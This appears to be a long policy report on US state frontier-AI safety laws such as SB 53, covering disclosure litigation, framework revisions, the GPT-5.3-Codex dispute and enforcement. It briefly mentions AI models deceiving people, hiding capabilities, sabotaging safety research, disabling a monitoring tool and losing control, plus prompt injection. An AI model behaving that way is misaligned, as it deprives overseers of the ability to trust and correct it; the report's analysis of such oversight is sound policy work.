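Existing state law best explains why the states treated employees differently. New York's general whistleblower law already covered serious dangers that break no law, while California's and Connecticut's covered only suspected lawbreaking. California and Connecticut passed new protections, and New York didn't. However, only New York's sponsor gave existing law as a reason. In California, opponents used the argument, and lawmakers rejected it, with some justification given the gap in the state's law. Illinois is a weak test of this explanation because its lawmakers copied California's protections almost word for word. Existing law also can't explain the differences over publication, since no older law in these states required developers to publish a safety framework.

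Cost is a weaker explanation. The working group mentioned the cost to companies of protecting contractors, and the trade groups complained about filing risk summaries every three months. The cost to the state might explain why Connecticut, a small state, didn't want confidential filings, which state staff would have to receive, store and read. But a company can post a document on its website without the state's help. New York's lawmakers also avoided this cost to the state by making large developers pay for the office that oversees them. None of the sponsors mentioned the state's own costs in their stated reasons.

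Industry opposition weakened the laws. A legislative committee acknowledged this in California, and in New York the lobbying to copy California preceded lower fines and the loss of the ban on risky releases. Industry opposition explains much less about why a state chose publication or whistleblower protection. Trade groups opposed the whistleblower section in California, but it passed. In New York, the employee section had been removed six months before Hochul rewrote the bill, and the companies that wanted her to copy California's law were asking for an act that protected whistleblowers.

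The dates make federal preemption, the displacement of state law by federal law, an unlikely explanation for the differences. President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14365 on December 11, 2025. According to the San Francisco Public Press, the order directs the US attorney general to sue to overturn state AI laws, and states that don't comply could lose broadband funding. By then, New York's lawmakers had already removed the employee section and California's act had been law for over two months. Hochul signed the RAISE Act eight days after the order, and Illinois passed the most demanding of the four acts the following summer.

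The threat of preemption may still have encouraged states to use the same definitions and similar duties. Trump's stated complaint was a patchwork of state rules, and a governor who copies California can answer that companies face nearly the same rules in both states. New York's act also covers only models with some link to the state, which MultiState thinks could help it survive a claim that it interferes with interstate commerce. Lawmakers had already included that limit in the version they passed in June, so it wasn't a response to the order.

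The order in which the states acted probably mattered more than preemption did. California's lawmakers had to argue over every duty from scratch. New York's governor then had a text that companies had already adapted to, Illinois's lawmakers could concentrate on audits, and Connecticut's could leave publication to California. No legislator seems to have given this reason, but it would explain why Connecticut's act, the third to pass, could be the least complete.

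## What are the objections to publication and to secrecy?

AI companies that wanted a narrower SB 53 worried that insiders would reveal proprietary information, and companies make a similar complaint about publication requirements. Critics also argue that mandatory publication helps attackers, rewards vague promises, makes companies less honest in their self-assessments and violates their freedom of speech. Confidential reporting avoids some of these problems but has others.

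### Trade secrets

One objection to publication is that it can expose trade secrets. A trade secret is information that is valuable because competitors don't have it and that its owner takes reasonable steps to protect. The most developed version of this objection comes from a lawsuit over another California law, AB 2013, which requires developers of generative AI to post a high-level summary of their training data. Elon Musk's xAI, since renamed SpaceXAI, sued in December 2025. In its complaint, quoted in the National Law Review's *The Unmaking of Grok* (2026), the company argues that the law "hands competitors a roadmap" to how companies train their models. It also argues that the state is taking its property without compensation, which the Fifth Amendment forbids.

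Sokhansanj (2026) explains in *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)* that such a claim depends partly on whether the owner could reasonably expect confidentiality when it developed the information. AB 2013 covers models released since January 2022, long before the law existed, which helps xAI. The claim would be weaker against SB 53's transparency reports, because they cover only models that a developer releases or substantially modifies after the act took effect.

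SB 53 also lets developers redact trade secrets from what they publish, which Sokhansanj calls a "safety valve". Even without redactions, a summary might not reveal any secrets. OpenAI and Anthropic have posted general summaries under AB 2013, and Mondaq's *XAI Challenges California's Training Data Transparency Act* notes that xAI itself acknowledges in its complaint that the law doesn't explain how detailed a summary must be.

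Most safety information, such as a model's failure on a chemical-weapons test, also doesn't reveal how to build a better model. The objection is stronger for new tests and safeguards, which can be expensive to develop and which a rival could copy for free. But the public would generally be better off if rivals copied a good safeguard.

### Help for attackers

A safety framework must describe how a company protects the weights of its unreleased models, so a thief might learn what defenses to expect. A terrorist might learn from a transparency report which model is best at helping with a weapon. A report that also described how testers got around the safeguards would be more dangerous.

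The best reply is that the act doesn't require that much detail. A company can write that it restricts access to its weights and checks those restrictions every year without naming the systems it uses. It can also redact information to protect public safety or its own cybersecurity. Attackers may find a released model's weaknesses by testing it, whatever the company publishes, but a customer who relies on the company's report may not know about the weaknesses it leaves out.

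This reply doesn't work for a model that only the company's staff can use, because outsiders can't test it. California therefore had a reasonable security argument for keeping summaries of the risks from internal use confidential, at least while the model stays inside the company.

### Vague promises

Because a state can penalize a company for breaking its own framework, the company's lawyers have a reason to recommend vague promises. In the earlier example, the law makes Company A's promise of an outside laboratory check more credible, but it also gives Company A a reason to make next year's promise as vague as Company B's promise to weigh the evidence.

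Defenders of publication can reply that people can at least see when a published framework is vague. Journalists and customers can compare the two companies and ask Company B why it won't commit to anything. That pressure may not be enough, especially if every company makes its framework vague at the same time.

A better solution would be to set a minimum level of detail. For each listed kind of catastrophe, lawmakers could require companies to include at least one measurable threshold, the test for it, and what they will do if a model crosses it. Company B would then have to make some promises outsiders could check, although it could still choose easy thresholds. Ziosi and colleagues list the level of detail in frameworks among the choices California faces as it implements SB 53. But the act doesn't clearly give any agency the power to demand more detail, so a firm minimum would probably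 need another vote in the legislature.

### Candid self-assessment

An engineer who writes "we don't know why the model did this" may be creating evidence for a future lawsuit. Technology & Marketing Law Blog's *Ninth Circuit Strikes Down Key Part of the CA Age-Appropriate Design Code* (2024) describes this problem in a different California law, which required businesses to assess the risks their websites posed to children. Officials could use an assessment to argue that a business knew about a risk and didn't fix it, or that it had done the assessment badly. A company facing this problem might ask lawyers to rewrite its assessments, or it might encourage staff to discuss their doubts by phone rather than in writing.

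SB 53 reduces this fear because it doesn't penalize a company for finding a danger. A company could owe up to $1 million for hiding an alarming test result in a misleading summary, but it owes nothing under the act for reporting the result honestly. An honest report might still help someone suing the company under another law, as California is suing OpenAI for creating a public nuisance.

Secrecy isn't a complete solution either. Under the children's law, the attorney general could ask a business for its assessments, and a company may fear the attorney general more than the public. Requiring companies to publish results but not internal debates would probably help more. If a law requires companies to report how many tests a model failed, engineers can still argue freely in private about why it failed them.

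### Compelled speech

The First Amendment limits the government's power to make people speak as well as its power to silence them, and it protects companies too. Whether a disclosure law survives depends largely on which of three tests the court applies:

- Under strict scrutiny, the state must show that the law serves a compelling interest and is narrowly tailored to it. Few laws pass.
- Under intermediate scrutiny, the usual test for commercial speech, the law must directly advance a substantial interest and be no more extensive than necessary.
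- The *Zauderer* standard, named after a 1985 Supreme Court case, is much easier to meet. The Volokh Conspiracy, a legal blog, describes it as covering "purely factual and uncontroversial information" about the terms on which a business offers its services, as long as the requirement isn't unjustified or unduly burdensome.

California wants courts to apply *Zauderer* to its AI laws, but the Supreme Court narrowed that standard in 2018. California had required pregnancy clinics, including some that tried to dissuade women from having abortions, to tell patients about abortions and other services that the state subsidized. In *National Institute of Family and Life Advocates v. Becerra* (*NIFLA*), the majority refused to apply *Zauderer* because the notice was about the state's services rather than the clinics' own, and because abortion is a controversial topic.

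The Supreme Court majority added that it wasn't questioning established health and safety warnings or purely factual, uncontroversial disclosures about products. Justice Stephen Breyer, who dissented, thought this assurance was likely to invite lawsuits, according to the National League of Cities' *Supreme Court Blocks Disclosure Requirements for California Pregnancy Clinics* (2018).

SB 53 is easier to defend than the clinic notice because developers describe their own products in their own words. But the risks they describe may be controversial. In *NAWG v. Bonta*, the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, considered a required cancer warning for glyphosate, a weedkiller. The court held that a claim that something causes cancer is controversial if it lacks a strong scientific consensus. Bommasani and colleagues acknowledge that experts disagree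 about how likely AI is to cause severe harm, so a developer could argue something similar about catastrophic risk. California could answer that SB 53 lets a developer report that it found no serious danger, whereas the state dictated what the weedkiller companies had to say.

### Social media reports and training data

The Ninth Circuit's September 2024 ruling in *X Corp. v. Bonta* is more awkward for SB 53. X Corp., another of Musk's companies, had challenged AB 587, a California law that required large social media companies to report to the state on how they defined and handled hate speech, disinformation and other contentious content. The court applied strict scrutiny and held that requiring these reports probably violated the First Amendment.

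The Volokh Conspiracy's *California Social Media Platform Reporting Mandate Likely Violates the First Amendment* (2024) quotes the Ninth Circuit's main reasoning, which was that a platform's existing policies may be commercial speech, but its "opinions about and reasons for those policies are different in character and kind." The decision left in place AB 587's requirement that platforms post their terms of service because X hadn't appealed over it, according to Technology & Marketing Law Blog's *Ninth Circuit Enjoins Much of California's Mandatory Editorial Transparency Law (AB 587)* (2024).

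The challenge to AB 2013 has gone better for the state so far. In March 2026, federal judge Jesus Bernal refused to block the law while the case continues. According to The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026), he found that the law probably regulates commercial speech, because information about training data helps customers choose between models. He thought it "strains credulity" to suggest that no consumer could use such information. He also rejected, for now, the argument that "high-level summary" is unconstitutionally vague, because the law lists the topics a summary must cover. SB 53 has a similar list for its summaries, so it would probably survive the same argument.

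The ruling was a limited victory for California. Bernal applied intermediate scrutiny instead of *Zauderer* and wrote that xAI had shown a "distinct possibility" of winning, though not a likelihood. xAI appealed and is asking for strict scrutiny, while California wants a more lenient test than Bernal used. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* warns that a broad ruling for xAI could endanger SB 53, the RAISE Act and the Illinois act. Ben Rashkovich, a lawyer whose organization filed a brief against xAI, told the outlet he expected the courts to lean toward California.

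Groups that defend free speech don't all oppose disclosure laws. In *9th Circuit*, the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press recounts that it supported X against AB 587, warning that such laws threaten the editorial independence of the press. But in *Public Needs Greater Transparency Into How Generative AI Systems Are Built*, the Knight First Amendment Institute describes its brief against xAI's request, in which it argues that states should have considerable freedom to require accurate, useful information about commercial products. The two positions are compatible, because a list of data sources reveals much less about a company's political views than its definition of hate speech does.

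A Ninth Circuit panel heard xAI's appeal on November 18, 2026. Atkins reported that the judges seemed skeptical of the company's case and cited the court's recent decisions upholding disclosure laws on drug prices and climate change (*9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law*, 2026). The panel doesn't appear to have ruled yet.

### The climate ruling and SB 53

The climate decision, *Chamber of Commerce v. Sanchez*, may be the best guide to how the Ninth Circuit would treat SB 53. On November 9, 2026, a divided panel considered two California laws. SB 253 requires large companies to report their greenhouse gas emissions. SB 261 requires companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue, the same figure as in SB 53, to publish reports on their financial risks from climate change.

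The Ninth Circuit allowed California to keep requiring companies to report emissions from their own operations and the energy they buy. WilmerHale's *Ninth Circuit Allows SB 253 Scope 1 and 2 Reporting to Proceed* (2026) explains that the judges treated these disclosures as factual commercial speech that matters to investors, and applied intermediate scrutiny without deciding whether *Zauderer* applied. The judges also credited studies that found emissions fell by about 7% to 8% when reporting was mandatory.

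But the court held that SB 261 is probably unconstitutional. According to Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026), the judges objected that companies would have to predict uncertain events, such as future laws and damage to their reputations, and make value-laden judgments on a politically contested subject. The judges thought California could have encouraged voluntary reports instead.

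No court has applied these decisions to SB 53, so the table gives only a rough estimate of how exposed each duty is.

| What SB 53 requires companies to publish | Most relevant ruling | Exposure |
|---|---|---|
| Basic facts, such as a model's release date and how far outside evaluators took part | Climate ruling on a company's own emissions | Low |
| Results of tests on the company's own model | Climate ruling on a company's own emissions | Fairly low |
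| The safety framework | *X Corp.*, on existing policies | Moderate |
| A justification for changing the framework | *X Corp.*, on reasons for policies | High |
| Summaries of catastrophic-risk assessments | Climate ruling on predictions of financial risk | High |

California's best defense of the risk summaries is that they concern product safety. A developer has to summarize assessments it made under its own framework, but doesn't have to predict future laws or take a position on government policy. A court might see the summaries as closer to a safety warning than to a climate-risk report. The state's case would be stronger with evidence that publication makes AI safer, as it had for some of the emissions rules, but SB 53 is too new to have produced much.

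Confidential filing might not solve the free-speech problem. In 2024 the Ninth Circuit also struck down the children's risk assessments, which businesses had to write and give to the attorney general on request. California could argue that those assessments were different because businesses had to judge whether content might harm children, while SB 53 is about weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. But the internal-use summaries would be harder to defend as commercial speech, because no customer or investor sees them.

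Nobody seems to have challenged SB 53 itself in court, perhaps partly because major developers already published frameworks and would gain little from a lawsuit. xAI is the most obvious candidate to sue, since in April 2026 it also sued over Colorado's law on high-risk AI, partly because that law requires disclosures about reducing bias (Cahill 2026, *xAI Sues To Enjoin Colorado's AI Act Before June 30 Effective Date*). Whistleblower protections are much less vulnerable to these arguments because they don't require a company to say anything about its models' risks.

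### Who checks the regulator?

If Cal OES received an alarming summary and ignored it, the public probably wouldn't find out. The agency's view of the Hugging Face breach became public only at a legislative hearing. A regulator that nobody can check may become too friendly with the companies it oversees, or make mistakes that nobody corrects.

Lawmakers can oversee an agency without making all its files public, but only if they can see those files themselves. SB 53 doesn't require Cal OES to show them individual filings.

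A cheap improvement would be for Cal OES to publish a quarterly list showing which large developers had filed a summary and whether the office had asked them any questions. The list would reveal no trade secrets or dangerous information. The idea has a precedent in New York, which already has to publish a list of the developers that file ownership statements.

### Can agencies use what they receive?

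Cal OES is a disaster agency, and an expert in wildfires can't necessarily judge the quality of a test for deception. SB 53 requires the office to review developers' incident reports but doesn't expressly require it to review their internal-use summaries. Ziosi and colleagues think California needs to strengthen its capacity to evaluate AI and has to decide how to sort the incident reports it receives.

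The office has at least started to acquire expertise. Michael Chen, who helped write that report while at the University of Oxford, is now at Cal OES. But the state has to compete with AI companies for a small number of experts. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who co-led Governor Newsom's working group and helped write the report, is now at Anthropic, and Dean Ball, one of its advisers, is now at OpenAI.

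If six large developers filed every quarter, Cal OES would receive 24 summaries a year, which two or three specialists could read carefully. But more staff wouldn't give the office clear power to demand the underlying assessments. New York's office may do better, since it can write rules and large developers must fund it.

### Researchers, insurers and customers

Confidential filings don't help scientists study AI failures, insurers price the risk of them or hospitals choose a model. Similar incidents at different companies might reveal a pattern, but each company knows only about its own incidents, and the regulator may not have time to look for patterns.

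One reply is that customers mainly need to know about products they can buy, which transparency reports cover, and that a regulator could warn the people most affected by a danger without publishing the whole filing. This is reasonable for customers but not for everyone else, because unreleased models can harm people who aren't customers. For example, an unreleased OpenAI model helped break into Hugging Face's systems, which didn't depend on Hugging Face buying anything from OpenAI.

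Insurers could use counts of incidents by type and severity, without company names. Cal OES's annual report could provide these counts, although a handful of incidents a year would be too few to price insurance accurately.

### Employee reports

Employee reports arrive irregularly. A regulator might get three in one month and none for the next two years, and the silence could mean that the companies are safe or that their employees are afraid. This is a good reason not to rely on employee reports alone, but an official can still act on a single report, so it isn't a good reason to discourage reporting.

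Employees can also be wrong. Someone who sees a model disable a monitoring tool may not know that colleagues had told it to as part of a test. But a report to the attorney general only starts an inquiry, and the company can explain what happened. Companies' own reports can be wrong too, and companies have more reason than most employees to make their models look safe.

Leaks are a more serious worry. A whistleblower might hand over a transcript that explains how to make a weapon, or code that a rival would want. California reduces the risk by protecting reports to officials but not to the press, and by exempting covered employees' reports from public-records requests. The attorney general's office could reduce it further by asking whistleblowers to describe dangerous material first, then arranging a secure way to inspect it.

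### What could each reader safely see?

Lawmakers can compromise between publication and secrecy by requiring redacted versions, delaying publication, or giving regulators more information than the public. These options are useful for tests of whether an AI model can help with biological weapons, because some of the information is very dangerous and some is harmless.

Suppose a developer asks 40 volunteers without scientific training to each write a plan for producing a dangerous virus. Half can use the developer's model and the internet, and half can use only the internet. Experts judge that 12 of the 20 plans written with the model would probably work, compared with 5 of the 20 written without it.

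The public could safely see those numbers once the company had put safeguards in place. The success rate was 60% with the model and 25% without it. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because a gap at least this large in either direction would still occur about 5% of the time if the model made no difference. A summary that mentioned only "some improvement" would leave out both facts without making anyone safer.

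Here is one way to divide up the rest:

| Reader | What they could have | What to withhold |
|---|---|---|
| The public, including customers and insurers | The general task, group sizes, results, the company's threshold and the type of safeguards | The virus, the questions, the answers and ways around the safeguards |
| Vetted outside researchers | Also the scoring method, individual scores and answers without the dangerous steps | Complete working answers |
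| State regulator | Also the full risk assessment, including experts' disagreements and how often the safeguards failed | Complete working answers, unless the regulator has cleared staff and secure storage |
| Federal biosecurity specialists | Everything, including the questions and answers | Nothing relevant to the danger |

Redaction works well here because the company can remove the name of the virus and still publish the results. But the company decides what to remove. It could redact the failure rate of its safeguards and claim that this protects public safety, when the number is mostly embarrassing. A regulator could catch this only if it had the unredacted version.

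Delaying publication is useful for information that becomes less dangerous over time. If testers find a way around a model's safeguards, the company could fix the problem and publish the method 90 days later, which would help other developers check their own models. Working instructions for making a virus would still be dangerous after five years. A law could therefore set different delays for different kinds of information, with no release date for the most dangerous kind. SB 53 requires companies to keep the information they redact for five years, but it doesn't require them to reconsider whether that information still needs to be secret.

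Giving regulators fuller versions would do the most to expose misleading summaries, but each extra copy could be stolen. Officials could avoid most of this risk by reading the most sensitive pages at the company's offices, as Illinois developers may require their auditors to do. The officials would still need enough expertise to judge whether a redaction was necessary or just convenient for the company.

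## What have the published documents revealed?

By November 2026, companies had been publishing documents under SB 53 for more than ten months. Outsiders had used these documents to spot one possible breach of the act within days, and to measure how often companies loosen their promises without clearly telling anyone. They had a much harder time checking what the companies wrote about the dangers of their models.

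### Who published a framework

Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University, said in Bloomberg Law's *AI Companies Wrestle With Compliance of California Safety Law* (2025) that the companies SB 53 would apply to were "basically already doing these things." This was mostly true of frameworks. In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) found twelve developers worldwide that had published one since the 2024 AI summit in Seoul, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, xAI and the South Korean company Naver. Zhu's collection includes new versions from after SB 53 took effect for all seven except OpenAI.

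Nobody seems to have shown that a large American developer missed the January 1 deadline. That would be hard to show, because the act doesn't require California to list the companies it covers, and outsiders often don't know how much computing went into a model. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) reports that three Chinese developers, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Z.ai, have no published framework. It is unclear whether the act requires any of them to publish one.

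Some of the frameworks give little detail. The institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce the risks of AI, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had published fuller ones, but that these sometimes lacked numerical thresholds, independent audits or a clear account of who makes the decisions. It couldn't tell which internal body at Google DeepMind could stop a release without the top executives' agreement. It found no procedure at xAI for deciding whether to release a model that had crossed a threshold, so the company could find a model dangerous and release it without breaking any promise. These gaps don't necessarily violate SB 53, which leaves such details to the company.

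### Two scorecards

The *AI Safety Index* grades nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas. The institute's staff gathered evidence up to June 3, 2026, from public documents and a company survey. Seven outside experts then graded each company in each area, and the institute averaged their grades. The numbers in the table use the American university scale, on which an A is 4.0.

| Company | Overall | Safety frameworks | Risk assessment | Information sharing |
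|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | B- | C+ | B+ |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | C+ | C+ | B- |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | C | C+ | B- |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | C- | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | D- (0.88) | D- | F | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- (0.87) | D- | F | D |
| xAI | F (0.65) | D | D- | D |
| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | F | F | D- |
| Mistral | F (0.33) | F | F | D- |

The three leading companies did better at sharing information than at assessing risk, which is roughly what one would expect if publishing is easier than testing. According to the Future of Life Institute, Meta's overall grade rose from D to D+ since the previous edition in December 2025, while OpenAI's fell from C+ to C and xAI's from D to F. These changes are too mixed to attribute to SB 53.

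The grades depend a good deal on the experts who assigned them. Each expert chose how to weight the indicators, and the institute keeps individual grades confidential, so readers can't see whether the experts agreed. One of them, Sneha Revanur, is president of Encode, which a California State Assembly committee lists as a sponsor of SB 53. The overall grade also covers matters that SB 53 doesn't regulate, such as military contracts, so Anthropic's C+ doesn't measure its compliance with the act. The grades use evidence only up to a month before the Hugging Face breach.

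The other scorecard, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), rated thirteen companies out of 100 solely on what they make public. The average was 40, which Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) describes as a significant fall from the year before. xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney each scored 14. Stanford HAI reports that neither shared anything about its models' risks or what it did to reduce them.

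The latest edition of the index came out in December 2025, so it can serve only as a baseline for judging SB 53. It graded models such as OpenAI's o3 and xAI's Grok 3, which newer models have replaced. Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025) shows that seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Meta, submitted their own reports, while the index's team wrote the reports for the other six, including Anthropic and xAI. A company that didn't take part might have lost points for information it had but hadn't made easy to find. One author, Kevin Klyman, took a job at Google in October 2025, but the team had finalized the scores by then and a colleague reviewed his work.

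The index also rewards disclosures that SB 53 doesn't require, such as information about training data and environmental impact, so a developer could comply fully with SB 53 and still score badly. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, companies that sell mainly to other businesses scored about five times as many points as the rest on "upstream" subjects, meaning what goes into building a model.

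The index is more useful as an argument for having a law. Its team concluded that a company's transparency depended mainly on how much the company cared about it, not on any industry-wide incentive. SB 53 requires even large developers that don't care about transparency to publish at least a framework and risk summaries.

### How companies change their promises

Both scorecards give a company's rating at one point in time. Zhu studied how frameworks change between versions by tracing 710 commitments through twelve revisions at seven companies.

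For each commitment, Zhu asked whether the revision had changed it materially, for example by turning "we will" into "we may" or raising the threshold that triggers a safeguard. Zhu then checked whether someone who read only the company's own account of the revision, such as a changelog or blog post, would learn about the change. Companies published an account for eight of the twelve revisions, which contained 392 material changes:

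- The account clearly identified 140 of them (36%).
- It mentioned the general subject of another 134 (34%), but not what had changed or in which direction.
- It didn't mention the other 118 (30%) at all.

Zhu calls the last two groups "silent" changes, which gives a combined rate of 64%. The lower figure of 30% is fairer to the companies, because a reader who knows which subject changed can compare the texts.

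Google DeepMind's framework had a threshold for a model "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x)" AI research compared with its pace in 2020–2024. The announcement of the new version described the thresholds as "sharpened", but this one now mentions only "historical rates" and no longer gives outsiders a number to check.

About three-quarters of the changes to existing commitments weakened, removed or relocated them, but companies also added 173 new commitments. Counting those additions, a little under half of all material changes weakened, removed or relocated a commitment. More worryingly, 70% of the weakened commitments were changed silently, compared with 52% of the strengthened ones. Zhu doesn't claim that anyone hid these changes deliberately. The people who write changelogs may be keener to describe what they have added.

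SB 53 hasn't obviously helped. The silent share was 60% in the three revisions published before the act took effect and 67% in the five published after. Eight revisions are far too few to show that the act made things worse, but it might make little difference because a company can justify a material change, as the act requires, without listing everything it changed. For example, it can justify a new approach to testing in two paragraphs without listing the nine promises it has altered. Zhu proposes requiring a list of every material change and its direction. Requiring a redline, a marked-up copy showing every edit, would also work, and a company could produce one with almost no effort.

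xAI published no account of any of its four revisions. The latest, from June 2026, made 44 material changes, of which 24 weakened or removed a commitment or moved it elsewhere. SB 53 was in force by then. Unless xAI published a justification that Zhu missed, it may have broken the act, although the act doesn't define a "material modification" and xAI could argue that this wasn't one.

Zhu's exact percentages warrant some caution because Anthropic's Claude models did much of the coding, including that of Anthropic's own framework, and no person other than Zhu checked it independently. Two other Claude models recoded a sample of 50 commitments. They agreed closely with Zhu on which changes were material but much less on which ones the company had properly announced. Their silent rates for the sample were 52% and 55%, against Zhu's 58%, so the general finding still holds.

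### Anthropic's pledge to pause

The most important revision came in February 2026, when Anthropic issued version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy and dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, like Anthropic, had weakened or abandoned pledges to pause unilaterally, and urged Anthropic to reverse its decision. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) presented the findings as a sign that the voluntary system had begun to erode before governments had built a lasting replacement.

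Anthropic explained at length why it was making the main change, which loosened its unilateral commitments. But its account clearly identified only 28 of the revision's 86 material changes. Zhu found that 56 of the 86 weakened, removed or relocated a commitment, 4 strengthened one and 26 were additions. Anthropic didn't mention, for example, that it had dropped a commitment to keep a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards. It is the only developer in the study that publishes redlines, and it did so for five of its seven revisions, but not for this one, its largest.

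SB 53 couldn't have prevented the change. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, had warned before the act took effect that a company could discard a commitment "simply by publishing an updated policy."

The pledge may never have been enforceable under the act. Anthropic has a separate Frontier Compliance Framework, first published in December 2025, whose rules for updates follow SB 53's wording almost exactly. If Anthropic publishes that framework to comply with the act, the attorney general could hold the company to it but perhaps not to the better-known policy. The ban on misleading statements would probably apply to both. By July 2026 the compliance framework was on its fourth version, and Anthropic had withdrawn the first three from its website. An outsider who wanted to know what the company was legally bound to do in March could consult only the changelog.

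A law forbidding companies to weaken their frameworks would give them a good reason to promise very little. Anthropic's change is also easier to defend than a broken promise, since a company that stops alone may let a less careful rival take the lead. Lawmakers who want to guarantee a pause would have to set the standard themselves, as New York's legislature tried to do with its abandoned ban on releasing unreasonably risky models.

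### Did GPT-5.3-Codex break OpenAI's framework?

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software, on February 5, 2026. Within five days, the Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies' policies, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53. OpenAI disputes the accusation (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*).

The accusation was based on two public documents. In its framework, OpenAI commits to special safeguards for models that pose a "high" cybersecurity risk. The safeguards are meant to stop a model from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding what it can do. OpenAI then announced that GPT-5.3-Codex was its first model to reach that risk level. The Midas Project found no sign that the company had put those particular safeguards in place before releasing the model. If it had not, OpenAI had broken its own framework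 and therefore the act.

OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework. It said the safeguards are necessary only when a model combines high cyber risk with "long-range autonomy", the ability to work independently for extended periods. It said GPT-5.3-Codex lacked that autonomy. OpenAI conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified the point in the model's system card.

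OpenAI's reply depends on two claims that an outsider can't easily settle. The first is about what the framework means. Nathan Calvin, Encode's general counsel, read the documents and didn't find them ambiguous. Courts often interpret an unclear contract against the party that wrote it, but SB 53 doesn't require them to read a safety framework that way. OpenAI also clarified its promise in the same document that announced the model, though it could have done so earlier. OpenAI had to publish a new version and a justification within 30 days only if the clarification materially changed the framework, rather than explaining the existing wording.

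The second claim is about the model. OpenAI based its conclusion on "proxy evaluations" and the judgment of its own experts, and acknowledged that it has no definitive test for long-range autonomy. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already topped public rankings for completing tasks autonomously. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card* (2026) also advertises the model's ability to take on "long-running tasks". This slightly supports the Midas Project's argument, but OpenAI also described users steering the model as it worked, and completing a long task under supervision doesn't demonstrate long-range autonomy.

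The accusation seems plausible but unproven on the public evidence. The attorney general's office told Nolan it was committed to enforcing the state's AI laws and could neither confirm nor deny an investigation. No public action on the allegation seems to have followed.

Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, called the possible breach embarrassing because SB 53 requires so little. But the case also shows why publication is useful. A small nonprofit with no inside information was able to compare a promise with a release in less than a week, and OpenAI had to explain itself in public. The Midas Project could not have made that comparison if OpenAI had sent the framework and the system card only to Cal OES.

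### What a system card can prove

System cards are the main public source on what a new model can do, and they vary a lot. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 with a 212-page card on the same day that OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex. The blogger thezvi noted in *ChatGPT-5.3-Codex Is Also Good At Coding* that OpenAI had offered far fewer words and test results. A long card gives critics more to work with, but they can also miss an alarming result deep inside it.

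OpenAI disclosed some unwelcome facts about GPT-5.3-Codex. It treated the model as highly capable in biology as well as cybersecurity, and applied extra biology safeguards. In the full card, *GPT-5.3-Codex*, it also warned that giving the model internet access could lead to leaked credentials and prompt injection, in which hidden instructions on a web page hijack the model. The table gives a rough estimate of how far an outsider could check the company's main claims.

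| OpenAI's claim | Can an outsider check it? |
|---|---|
| Users can choose which websites the model may visit | Yes, by using the product |
| The model is highly capable in biology | Partly, but the safeguards get in the way and the tests can be dangerous |
| The model isn't highly capable of improving AI itself | Hardly, because a realistic test would need a developer's own research tasks and computers |
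| The model lacks long-range autonomy | Partly, but OpenAI decides how much autonomy is too much |

The reassuring claims are mostly harder to check than the others. This isn't necessarily OpenAI's fault, since showing that a model has an ability is easier than proving that it lacks one.

Even an accurate test result can mislead readers who don't know how the company ran the test. Suppose a model succeeds at a hacking task in 20% of attempts. Over ten independent attempts, its chance of succeeding at least once is 1 − 0.8^10, or about 89%. A company could truthfully report either figure, but the second matters more for an attacker who can keep trying. A model that fails a test might also have passed with better instructions or more time. If a summary leaves out the number of attempts, the tools and the time limit, readers can't tell whether the model is safe or the test was too weak to show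 what it can do.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) argues that outsiders can verify a developer's safety claims rigorously only with "deep, secure access to non-public information". Illinois's auditors will have some access of that kind from 2028, but in California, outsiders must rely on the developer's published model or system card.

### Has California enforced the act?

As of mid-November 2026, there was no public sign that California had fined a company under SB 53 or brought its own case accusing one of violating it. Officials may be investigating in private.

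The California Department of Justice said in *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) that it was monitoring the AI industry's compliance with California laws more broadly. The department says it is ready to enforce two newer laws, one on companion chatbots for children and one on toys with chatbots in them, but the announcement doesn't mention SB 53.

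In a lawsuit against OpenAI, the California Attorney General alleges that the company misled the public about its monitoring and its secure testing environments, and that it "failed to comply with its own internal policies". The alleged conduct looks a lot like a breach of SB 53, but the complaint's title page doesn't cite the act. SB 53 could still become part of the case, because a business practice that breaks another law can also count as unfair competition.

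The older laws let the state seek remedies that SB 53's penalty section does not provide. The state wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct, and it wants a court to order changes in how the company works. For penalties, IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) reports that the state is asking for $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If a court counted each of the 80 losses of control that OpenAI admitted to as one violation by each of the two named OpenAI entities, the total would be $400,000, less than SB 53's maximum for a single violation. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified, the Associated Press reported.

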